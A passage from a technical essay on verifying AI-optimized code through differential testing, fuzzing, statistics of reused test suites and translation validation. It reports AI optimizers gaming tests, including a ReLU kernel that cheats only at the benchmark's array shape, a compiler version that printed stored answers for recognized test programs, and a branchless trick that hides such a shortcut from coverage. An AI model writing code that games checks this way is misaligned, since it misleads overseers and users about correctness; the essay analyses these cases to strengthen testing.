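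Most programs have some requirement like this for their inputs. Binary search, for example, needs a sorted list. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a tool that has a language model write the generator. The tool then checks that the generator compiles, that it turns 100 random byte sequences into inputs without an error, and that the reference program finishes normally on each input. If a check fails, the model gets up to three attempts. In the evaluation, only 8 of about 459,000 generated inputs made a reference program fail.

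Those checks catch a generator that produces invalid inputs, but not one that leaves out valid inputs. A ReLU generator that draws only from [0, 1) would pass all three.

*Coverage guidance* helps a tool explore the range of inputs the generator allows. A coverage-guided fuzzer changes earlier inputs at random and records which parts of the program each new input runs. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Dristi and Dwyer's tool measures coverage in both programs, because a candidate may have branches that the reference program lacks.

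Dristi and Dwyer tried their fuzzer on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, with at most 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds per pair by default. Half of the pairs consisted of a reference program and a mutant of it, and the other half consisted of a reference program and a separately written program. The fuzzer detected every mutant that behaved differently from its reference, but only 92% of the separately written programs that did. Dristi and Dwyer used the benchmarks' own tests to decide which programs differed, so ordinary tests had exposed the 8% that the fuzzer missed. An optimizer that replaces an algorithm produces something closer to a separately written program than to a mutant.

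Tests can also target the changed code. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) starts from a developer's proposed change to a Python project. If the changed function is internal, the tool traces its callers back to a public function that a test can call. A language model writes the tests, is told which changed lines they did not run, and tries again until the tests cover every changed line or coverage stops rising.

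The tool counts changed lines in both the old and new versions. This matters for optimization because lines that an optimizer deleted exist only in the reference program, and a test that never runs them there is unlikely to reveal their removal. Across 463 proposed changes, the tests ran 90.7% of the changed lines on average and exposed a difference in behavior for 78.2% of the changes. These differences were not necessarily mistakes, since developers often change behavior on purpose.

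### Comparing results and reducing a failure

The comparison has to apply the relation the tester chose, including its tolerances and which effects count. Hu and colleagues compare outputs and types of error after removing details such as timestamps. Dristi and Dwyer's tool compares only return values and printed output, and it treats the programs as agreeing when both fail, so a candidate that crashes where the reference program reports a helpful error would pass.

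Hu and colleagues also rerun every test on both versions and discard it if either result changes. This avoids false alarms, but it would be a poor rule for judging an optimizer's candidates. A candidate GPU kernel whose threads interfere with one another may give a different answer on each run, and the rule would discard the tests that reveal this. If the reference program's results stay the same across runs and the candidate's do not, the tester should reject the candidate and keep the test.

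Each program also needs its own copy of the input. Suppose a ReLU candidate fills the input array with zeros and returns it. If the tool then runs the reference program on the same array, the reference program also returns zeros, so the outputs agree even though the candidate is wrong.

When the tool finds a difference, it simplifies the input much as property-based testing tools shrink a counterexample. McKeeman used 23 transformations, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept each change that preserved the failure. This typically reduced a random program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

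Reducing an input can move it outside the domain where the old and new programs must agree. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, found that existing reducers for C introduced undefined behavior, which made the reduced programs useless as evidence. The reducer must therefore check at every step that the input is still valid.

A reduced input can also help explain a shortcut. For GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, a reducer could set every number in the array to zero except a single −1. But it could not remove a row or a column, because the failure disappears at any other shape. A 4,096 by 393,216 array with one nonzero number is a strong hint that the kernel checks the shape.

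### Csmith's random C programs

Yang and colleagues ran the best-known campaign of this kind with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Each generated program prints a checksum, a single number that summarizes the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each one with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimization levels, and compared the checksums. If most compilers agreed, the researchers suspected a bug in the others.

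This works only if each test program has a single correct result. The version of the C standard that Csmith follows lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, and it allows compilers to produce different results for a program that depends on any of them. Csmith avoids some of these behaviors by, for example, giving every variable an initial value and never writing a function that calls itself. It also tracks where each pointer may point as it generates the program, and discards any new code that it cannot show to be safe. For operations whose safety depends on values at run time, it adds checks to the program. Arithmetic that might overflow goes through a wrapper function that tests for overflow first, and a remainder operation keeps array indexes in range.

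Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, although CompCert's wrong code came from parts that had not been proved correct.

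Some of these failures were rare. When the researchers ran a million random programs through a range of GCC versions, version 4.5.0 produced wrong code for 0.0054% of them, or about one in 18,500. Larger test programs found more bugs, up to an average size of 81 kilobytes, probably because a large program combines more features of the language. In a week of testing, Csmith exposed 86 distinct crashes, while McKeeman's generator exposed 9.

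The bugs closely resemble an optimizer's mistakes. Yang and colleagues describe a typical optimization as an analysis, a safety check and a transformation that runs only if the check passes. Faulty safety checks were the most common cause of the wrong-code bugs. For example, GCC wrongly concluded that a calculation would overflow and replaced `(x/-1)!=1` with 0, although the expression equals 1 when *x* is 0. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel also applied a transformation based on the wrong check.

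High line coverage is weak evidence that a candidate is correct, though a line that no test has run is still worth investigating. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's test suite raised the share of GCC's lines that ran from 75.13% to 75.58%, and the gain for LLVM was smaller still. Yet Csmith found hundreds of bugs that the existing suites had missed. Most of these bugs must have been in lines that the suites already ran, but with values or combinations of features that did not expose the fault.

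### Deleting code that a test never runs

Csmith's comparisons need several compilers or several settings. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, found a way to test a compiler against itself, by changing the program that it compiles. Their tool, Orion, works in three steps:

1. Run a program *P* on a set of inputs *I*, and record the outputs and which statements ran.
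2. Delete some of the statements that did not run, chosen at random. Call the result *Q*.
3. Compile *Q* with optimizations on, run it on *I*, and compare the outputs with the recorded ones.

The deleted statements never ran on *I*, so

*Q*(*i*) = *P*(*i*) for every *i* in *I*.

Le and colleagues call such programs *equivalent modulo inputs*. The two programs may behave differently on other inputs, and the compiler has to produce code that is correct for every input. A deletion can therefore change which optimizations the compiler applies without changing the correct outputs on *I*.

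In one example, a function in a program from GCC's test suite made ten checks and called `abort` if any failed. None failed, so Orion could delete calls to `abort`, and it deleted five. The function was now short enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy it into the code that called it. Two optimizations with conflicting assumptions about memory then interacted, and Clang produced wrong code. The original program had compiled correctly on every compiler the researchers tried.

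In eleven months, the method led to 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, of which 95 were wrong-code bugs. It found about as many wrong-code bugs in GCC as Csmith had found over several years, even though GCC's developers had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith found. Nearly all of the bug reports came from editing programs that Csmith had generated, so the method did not replace Csmith. Sun, Le and Su later extended the idea to code that does run (*Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*).

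In *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*, Regehr presents the method as a way around the oracle problem and relates it to metamorphic testing. The metamorphic relation is that deleting a program's unused statements must not change the compiled program's outputs on the inputs *I*.

Equivalence modulo inputs is also exactly what a candidate must satisfy to pass a test suite. If *I* is the set of test inputs and *P* is the reference program, then every *Q* that Orion creates passes the suite. Many of these programs are in the specification gap, because they lack code needed for other inputs. Le and colleagues could ignore those inputs because they only wanted to test the compiler, but an optimizer's users cannot ignore them. Orion produced millions of variants with about 1,000 lines of C++ and 500 lines of shell scripts, so programs in the gap can be found without intelligence or intent.

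### How often AI rewrites change behavior

Compilers apply rules that engineers have reviewed, while a language model may rewrite a program in any way. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) measures how often such rewrites change a program's behavior. Dristi and Dwyer gave six models 364 Python programs from three benchmarks and asked them to make each program faster and, separately, simpler. They told the models to return a program unchanged if they could not improve it safely.

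The models produced 4,368 rewrites, of which 3,538 compiled and did not time out. The researchers ran each of these and its original on 1,000 generated inputs for a whole program, or 2,000 for a single function, and rejected the rewrite if any output differed.

By that test, 933 rewrites (26%) changed the program's behavior. The rate ranged from 19% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 35% for Mistral's Codestral. Overall, the models made mistakes about equally often when asked for faster programs as when asked for simpler ones, but GPT-4o made more mistakes on all three benchmarks when asked for faster programs.

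Of the 933 faulty rewrites, 202 (about 22%) passed the benchmarks' own tests. One benchmark averaged 21 tests per problem and another averaged 3, yet the tests missed nearly the same share of faulty rewrites on both. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests follow the same path through the program. If all the rewrites that agreed with their originals also passed the tests, about 7% of the rewrites that passed were faulty.

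Most of the models were old by the time the results appeared in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and only Olmo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI, was recent. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often current models make mistakes. The share of mistakes that tests miss may change less with newer models, because it depends partly on the tests. But each model made a single attempt and received no feedback. A loop that discards every rewrite that fails the tests and keeps the fastest of the rest would produce a different mix of correct and incorrect rewrites, probably with a larger share of incorrect ones.

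### A shortcut that works at only one shape

Differential testing immediately exposes the simplest ReLU shortcut, which is to return the input unchanged. If the generator draws numbers from [−1, 1) and the tolerance is 0.01, any number below −0.01 reveals the mistake. About half of the numbers fall in that range, so a test on an array of 20 random numbers would miss the mistake about once in a million tries.

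GPT-5.5's kernel is much harder to catch, because it takes the shortcut only on arrays of 4,096 by 393,216. If a generator picks the number of rows from 1 to 10,000 and the number of columns from 1 to 1,000,000, it will pick that shape about once in ten billion tries, so a million random arrays have about one chance in 10,000 of including it. In practice the chance is usually zero, because an array of that shape takes up 6.4 gigabytes and a tester who wants to run many tests will generate small arrays. The hidden inputs in *KernelBench-Verified* exposed the shortcut because they had the same shape as the benchmark's inputs and differed only in their numbers.

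The inputs must therefore include every configuration used in deployment. For a GPU kernel, this means the shapes, the number formats, the memory layout of the arrays and the processor model. McKeeman similarly points out, under the heading "Forgotten Inputs", that command-line options, configuration files and environment variables are inputs too. The first test he ran with randomly chosen compiler options exposed a bug.

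Each configuration also needs varied values, because the shortcut's mistake appears only when the guarded shape and a negative number occur together. Testing the guarded shape on numbers from [0, 1) and other shapes on negative numbers would cover both conditions separately but miss the mistake. If a network uses five shapes and two number formats, the tester needs varied values for all ten combinations.

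Coverage can help to find a guard. On random shapes, the branch that returns the input never runs, so a coverage report lists it, and the tester can read the shape from the code and add it to the inputs. But an optimizer can write the same shortcut without a branch. A kernel that works directly on the input array could compute how many numbers to process as

*n* × (1 − *m*),

where *n* is the size of the array and *m* is 1 for the guarded shape and 0 for any other. At the guarded shape the kernel processes nothing and leaves the array as it was. At every other shape it runs all of its code, so the coverage report shows nothing missing.

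A safer approach is to add a guard that runs the candidate only on tested configurations and the reference program on all others. A new shape runs at the old speed until someone tests it. Looking up a shape takes almost no time compared with processing the array.

The guard deals with configurations because there are few of them, but there are too many possible values to list. A candidate might check the first 20 numbers in an array and return the array unchanged if none is negative. If the signs are random, about one array in a million triggers this shortcut. Real data might trigger it far more often, for example if many arrays begin with 20 or more zeros. Recording inputs from real use and replaying them on both programs would expose the error if the recordings include such arrays.

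### Mistakes that both programs share

Differential testing cannot reveal a mistake if both programs give the same wrong output. In the 1980s, researchers debated how often this happens in *N-version programming*, a method proposed in 1978 for making software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the output that the majority produce. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

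Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th version, which they had checked with special care.

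Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed on two of them. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, at least two would have failed on about 127 tests.

Some parts of the problem seem to have been hard for everyone. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one programmer checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which the first version also failed.

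Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misstating how it was done. The count overstates the danger for differential testing in one respect, because it includes tests on which two versions failed in different ways, and a comparison would detect those differences.

Compilers look better by this measure. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer for a Csmith program. They suggest that most compiler bugs are in code that works on the compiler's internal form of the program, which differs widely between compilers. The students solved the same geometry problems, so they had more chances to misunderstand the same thing.

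A candidate usually resembles its reference program more than the students' versions resembled one another, because the optimizer starts from the reference code. If the reference program doesn't handle the 180-degree case, the candidate will probably omit it too. No comparison of the two will reveal the omission, because differential testing checks the candidate against the reference program rather than the intended behavior.

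AI has made N-version programming easy. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program from one specification. A tester could look for bugs in the reference program by comparing its output with the majority output of these versions. However, versions from one model probably share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students, so their agreement is weak evidence that an output is correct.

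### Comparing production code with a proved model

Amazon's developers reduced the risk of a faulty reference program by proving facts about it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. The team wrote a production version in Rust, a language suited to fast software, and a simple model in Lean, the language for programs and proofs. The model serves as the specification.

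The model has 1,673 lines, while the production code for the same components has about 11,600. The developers proved properties of the model in Lean, such as that it denies a request if any rule forbids it, even if other rules allow it. They then used a coverage-guided fuzzer to generate rules, data and requests, ran both versions on them and compared the decisions. They repeat this every day, for six hours per test, and most of the tests generate millions of inputs.

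The proofs and the random tests found different bugs. Work on the proofs exposed four, all in the validator, which checks rules for type errors before anyone uses them. One could make the validator run forever, and Disselkoen and colleagues think it would have been hard to find by testing. Random testing found 21 more. Comparing the Rust code with the model exposed ten, including one in an outside package that reads internet addresses. The other eleven came from property-based tests, most of them on parts that have no model. Six of these eleven appeared when the developers checked that printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule.

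If the tool picks rules and data independently, most rules refer to things that do not exist, and the tests exercise little except error handling. The developers wrote one generator that makes rules with matching types and another that allows mismatches. They hoped to rely on the second alone, with coverage guidance leading it to well-typed rules as well, but this did not work, so they kept both.

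A project with this arrangement could let an optimizer rewrite the Rust code, then compare every candidate with the model. The comparison need not be slow, since Cedar's model took a median of 6 microseconds to decide a request and the Rust code took 10. But the proofs apply only to the model. The project would still rely on random tests to check the Rust code against the model, and those tests could miss a shortcut in the code, just as tests on random shapes miss the ReLU shortcut.

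### Locating a fault in a large program

A comparison may show that a large program is wrong without showing where. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes this problem in a project at Anthropic. Carlini had 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, with little human supervision. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel.

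While the agents worked through test suites, each could take a different failing test. But compiling the kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents kept finding the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as the oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it failed, the script compiled more of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files. The agents also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

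The same method works for an optimizer that changes many functions at once. If the new functions accept and return the same data as the old ones, the tester can build a program from a random mixture of the two and find which changes cause a difference. The optimizer can then keep the other changes.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback that the agents received. He warns that the program that checks the agents' work must be nearly perfect, or they will solve the wrong problem. In a small example from his own project, the agents could not produce the compact 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors, so their compiler calls GCC for that step, which Carlini describes as cheating. An optimizer with access to the reference program could similarly produce a candidate that calls that program or reads its stored outputs. The candidate would agree with the reference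 program on every test, so the tester should run the two separately and keep the reference program and its outputs out of the candidate's reach.

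## What a clean test run means when the optimizer keeps searching

Suppose a candidate agrees with its reference program on 10,000 generated inputs. If the candidate was finished before the inputs were drawn, simple statistics limit how often it can be wrong. The limit is much weaker if an optimizer reached the candidate by trying changes against those same inputs and keeping the ones that passed, and after enough tries it disappears.

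### Ten thousand passes by a fixed program

Let *p* be the probability that a program gives a wrong answer on a random input. If a tester draws *n* inputs independently, the program passes on all of them with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ exp(−*pn*).

If *p* is above ln(1/δ)/*n*, the probability of passing all *n* tests is below δ. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so after *n* passes and no failures, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 3/*n*. For 10,000 passes, that limit is 0.03%. The 95% describes the method, meaning that a program that is wrong more often than the limit would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time.

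The limit holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. On KernelBench's inputs, a ReLU that returns its input unchanged has *p* = 0.

Tests can miss rare errors even when their inputs come from the right distribution. The ReLU shortcut that checks only an array's first 20 numbers fails on about one random array in a million, so it passes 10,000 tests 99% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it would require about three million tests.

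### Estimating what the tests have not reached

The 3/*n* limit uses only the number of passes. Fuzzing researchers get more information from the same run by recording which parts of the program each input reached. They often use the Good-Turing estimator. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts how Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented it while breaking German naval codes.

Suppose 10,000 inputs each take one path through a program, and 12 of those paths are taken by only one input. Any of the inputs could have come last, and the last input would have taken a new path only if no other input had taken it. That is true of 12 inputs, so the estimated probability that the next input takes a new path is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

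*Residual risk* is the probability that the next input reveals a bug when none has so far. If every new bug shows up as new behavior, the probability of new behavior is an upper limit on this risk. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) estimates this limit for one fuzzing campaign at 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after a day.

The estimate can be far too high when one input reaches a lot of new code. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input takes a long path through about a thousand new blocks of code. Counting blocks gives an estimate of 10.21, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one block no other input reached. Three of the hundred inputs did, so their estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth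 of the older method's.

An estimate that is too high only wastes testing time, but the estimate for an optimizer's candidate can also be too low. The ReLU shortcut that avoids a branch runs the same lines on every shape, so coverage stops growing and the estimate falls toward zero even though the bug remains.

The method also assumes that each input comes from the same distribution. But a coverage-guided fuzzer learns from earlier inputs, so its chance of finding a given error rises as it runs, as Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. For security, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to an attacker who has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. An optimizer that reads and rewrites the code falls outside that limit.

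The returns from running more tests diminish quickly. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analyzed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug in a fixed time took exponentially more machines. If a hundredfold increase finds five new bugs, another finds about five more, or fewer. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by rescaling the recorded times and ignored the overhead of coordinating them, so the resources needed in practice would be greater.

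Such a pattern would arise if bugs differ enormously in how often they occur. Doubling the number of tests would then expose only the few additional bugs that are at least half as common as the rarest ones found so far. An optimizer can use one line of code to write a condition that holds for one input in a million, but a tester needs about three million random inputs to notice it.

### Many candidates and one test suite

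Testing many candidates gives a faulty one more chances to pass by luck. Suppose someone writes down *k* candidates before drawing the test suite. A candidate that fails on more than a share ε of all inputs passes *n* tests with probability at most exp(−ε*n*). The probability that at least one such candidate passes is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, *k* exp(−ε*n*). Setting this equal to δ gives

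ε = ln(*k*/δ)/*n*.

If an optimizer tries 100,000 candidates against 10,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that every candidate that passes all the tests fails on at most 0.15% of inputs. With only one candidate, the limit would be 0.03%. The number of candidates matters little because the limit depends on its logarithm.

An optimizer chooses its candidates as it goes, building on the ones that passed, so mistakes that the test suite misses can accumulate in the program. Suppose inputs fall into 10,000 equally likely kinds, and the optimizer tries 1,000 changes in turn. Each change saves a little time by skipping work that one kind of input needs.

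Each change breaks a different 0.01% of inputs. A suite of 10,000 random inputs includes none of the inputs that a given change breaks with probability (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The optimizer therefore keeps about 370 of the 1,000 changes and undoes the rest. Its final program passes every test but fails on about 3.7% of inputs, over 100 times the limit for a fixed program. This happens even though the optimizer never sees a test.

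A limit for this case comes from counting the programs that the optimizer could have submitted. Its first candidate does not depend on the suite. Its second may depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possibilities, and there are four for the third. Over *k* candidates that makes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ programs, which is less than 2ᵏ. The optimizer's rules determine this whole list before the tester draws the suite, so the earlier argument applies with 2ᵏ in place of *k*:

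ε = (*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*n*.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this result. With 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, the limit is about 7% after 1,000 answers, so the 3.7% in the example is more than half of the worst case. Beyond about 14,400 answers, the limit exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. A suite must therefore grow in proportion to the number of answers drawn from it. *The Generic Holdout* also notes that *n* samples support exponentially many questions if they are fixed in advance, but only linearly many if each question depends on earlier answers.

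These formulas assume that the tester draws the inputs independently from one distribution, which rules out a coverage-guided fuzzer. They also assume that the oracle is right, that a candidate behaves the same way in testing as in use, and that the optimizer receives no information about the suite except the verdicts. If the optimizer can predict the seed of the random number generator, it can compute every test input and store the answers. Timings on the hidden inputs would also give it extra information, but timings from a separate public workload are safe. The formulas still hold if the model makes random choices, because the argument works for each possible sequence of them.

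### Giving the optimizer fewer answers

All of these limits have the form ln(*N*/δ)/*n*, where *N* is the number of programs that the optimizer could have submitted. A tester can reduce *N* by revealing less. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 tests per candidate and 95% confidence, the limits are:

| What the optimizer learns about each candidate | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| How many tests it passed | 92% |
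| Whether it passed them all | 7% |
| Whether it passed them all, until the tenth rejection | 0.6% |
| Whether it passed them all, with new tests every time | 0.1% |

Test suites commonly report the number of tests passed. With 10,000 tests, each result can then take 10,001 values instead of just pass or fail. An optimizer can use changes in this score to work out which shortcuts the suite does not detect.

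Retiring the suite after the tenth rejection helps because few sequences of answers contain so few rejections. The rule cuts the number of possible programs to consider from 10³⁰¹ to about 10²³. Dwork and colleagues call this kind of method SparseValidate. In the example with 10,000 kinds of input, the suite rejects 63% of the changes, so it would reach its tenth rejection after about 16 of them. The optimizer should therefore search with visible tests and submit to the hidden suite only the candidates that seem likely to pass.

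Drawing new tests after the optimizer has finalized each candidate gives the lowest limit. Earlier test results contain no information about the new inputs, so the formula for candidates chosen in advance applies again. Each candidate still runs on 10,000 inputs, so the only extra work is generating the new inputs and running the reference program on them.

Scientists rarely have the option of testing on fresh data. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues write that collecting fresh data was the only safe approach known before their work, but that it is so costly that researchers often reuse old data. A tester with an input generator can get fresh data using little computer time. Some tests are still scarce, such as recorded customer requests or cases where a person has to work out the right answer, and testers need to be more careful when reusing them.

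### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' method for reusing scarce data, Thresholdout, keeps one visible dataset and one hidden dataset, the *holdout*. For each question, it does the following:

1. It computes an average on both datasets, such as the share of correct answers.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, it returns the visible average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
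3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden average with noise and charges the analyst's budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers nearly independent of any single item in the holdout, so an analyst cannot gradually fit a program to those items. A holdout of n items can check a number of questions exponential in n, as long as the number that fail is at most about quadratic in n.

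To test the method, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 random variables and random yes-or-no labels, so no prediction rule could be right more than half the time. An analyst then selected variables that correlated with the labels in both the visible and the hidden data. With ordinary reuse of the hidden data, a rule built from 500 variables appeared to be right 63% of the time. With Thresholdout, this apparent advantage over chance disappeared.

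*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit repeatedly and see a score from hidden data. Its method announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the margin is 0.01, the method can announce a new score only about 100 times, so the entrant learns little from thousands of attempts. An optimizer works in much the same way, since it only needs to know whether a candidate beats the current best.

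The rule needs an adjustment for parallel searches. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the hidden data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. Twenty optimizers that share results are like one entrant with twenty accounts.

Both methods suit average scores, such as speed on a hidden workload, better than correctness. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 0.04 in their experiment. At that setting, a program that passes all the visible tests but fails 1% of the hidden ones will usually get back its perfect visible score. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 hidden items, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees the best score only to within about 0.2.

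These are worst-case guarantees, and results in real contests can be better. When Blum and Hardt replayed the submissions to a photo-rating competition, they found little overfitting even under the host's ordinary scoring, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. But people who submit a few entries a day have far fewer chances to overfit the hidden data than a program that submits thousands.

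### Rare inputs that matter

None of these methods covers an error on inputs that are rare in the tests but important in use. A service that answers a million requests a day and fails on 0.03% of them gives 300 wrong answers a day. Those errors matter far more if they fall on the 300 largest payments than if they are scattered at random.

A test suite may omit some kinds of input altogether. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) examined the C compiler that Carlini's team of agents wrote. It passes a standard GCC suite of more than 900 programs, but only 83.3% of the paper's 299 hidden tests. It passed over 97% of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs. Most of its failures came from invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, which it compiled without reporting an error. The GCC suite contains only valid programs, so passing it could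 not have revealed these failures.

A tester who knows which kinds of input matter can test each kind separately. If a GPU kernel has ten combinations of shape and number format, 10,000 passing tests of each show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.05% in all ten at once. These tests don't cover kinds of input that the tester did not think of, which is one reason to want a proof that covers every input.

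Experience with compilers might suggest that such rare errors hardly matter. Marcozzi and Tang (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, sampled past bugs that made Clang and LLVM silently produce wrong code, all found by four fuzzers. They compiled 309 Debian packages, with more than 10 million lines of code, to see what each bug changed. Almost half of the bugs altered the compiled code of at least one package, usually a very small part of it. The test suites of all the affected packages produced only two failures.

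Test suites miss some bugs, so Marcozzi and Tang also read some of the altered code. The changes they read either had no effect on the program's behavior or affected it only in very specific circumstances. That is good evidence about accidental bugs in a mature compiler, whose users had presumably already reported the common ones.

The result probably does not apply to an optimizer. Compiler bugs occur regardless of whether they save time, but an optimizer keeps a shortcut only if it runs often enough in the timed workload to make the program faster. To pass, the shortcut must also rarely give a wrong answer in the tests. Both conditions are easy to meet when the tests differ from real use, as they did for GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel.

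### Gains that vanish outside the public test

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier paper from the *SpecBench* team, measured how often an optimizer's progress carries over to a harder evaluation that it cannot see. The paper appeared at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each worked on 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench and 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of scheduling, packing and similar problems. Each setup had three runs of 100 steps.

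For kernels, the public score was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the private score was the speed of training a whole neural network that used it. In 73.8% of the kernel optimizations, the public score improved but the private score did not. The same happened in 46.8% of the ALE-Bench optimizations, where the public score used a few problem instances and the private score used the full set.

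As the search continued, the gap between the public and private success rates on the kernel tasks grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the real improvements, and that later steps increasingly find changes that help only in the public test.

They label all of these cases reward hacking, which is too broad. A correct kernel can run faster on its own and make no difference to training if the operation takes up little of the total time. Other kernels did not work for training, for example because they disabled the gradients a network needs to learn. The ALE-Bench result is closer to the statistical problem of reusing a small test suite, but it rests on only ten tasks and varied widely between runs.

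Asking the model to review its own search for signs of cheating gave inconsistent results. On the kernel tasks, reviewing after a random 15% of steps lowered the cheating rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviewing after 10% or 20% of steps did not help. Reviewing after each improvement lowered the rate on the kernel tasks to 59.1% but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%.

In one *SpecBench* run, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to write a C compiler, and a search procedure kept the version that passed the most visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version recognized the test programs and printed stored answers. The search chose it because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

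Making more of the tests visible did not reliably narrow the gap between visible and hidden scores. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

However, longer searches do not always lead to more cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used the same kind of public and private kernel scores to test successive generations of agents that had rewritten their own supporting software. Reward hacking declined in later generations. The score used to select the agents was separate from the feedback they saw while working, to keep them from gaining by inflating their own results. The experiment does not show which rewrites caused the decline.

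## Proving that each rewrite preserves behavior

Fresh hidden tests can show that a candidate rarely fails, but not that it never fails, whereas a proof can cover every input. If acceptance requires a proof that the candidate preserves the reference program's behavior, an optimizer gains nothing by dropping work that the tests don't exercise, because the proof must also hold for the inputs that need that work.

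### Checking each rewrite instead of the optimizer

One way to get this guarantee is to prove the optimizer itself correct. CompCert's developers did this for a C compiler, so its users don't need a separate proof for each program they compile. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) notes that such proofs take a lot of work and apply to only one source language and one set of tools. AI optimizers pose a further problem because a language model has no fixed set of rewriting rules to prove correct.

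*Translation validation* checks each rewrite instead of proving the optimizer itself correct. A separate program, the validator, takes the old and new versions of the code and tries to prove that the new one preserves the old one's behavior. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed the method in 1998, and George Necula applied it to an optimizing compiler in 2000. The validator does not need information about how the optimizer found a rewrite, so it can check rewrites from a compiler, a language model or a random search. But each rewrite needs its own proof, and the validator may fail to find one even when the rewrite is correct.

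The optimizer can also write the proof, and a simpler program can check it. This was impractical for most projects when people had to write the proofs, but language models now write many of them.

### Asking a solver where two programs differ

A version of ReLU for 32-bit whole numbers shows how a validator works. The reference program is

*r*(*x*) = 0 if *x* < 0, and *r*(*x*) = *x* otherwise.

A candidate avoids the comparison by working on the bits directly:

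*c*(*x*) = *x* & ~(*x* >> 31).

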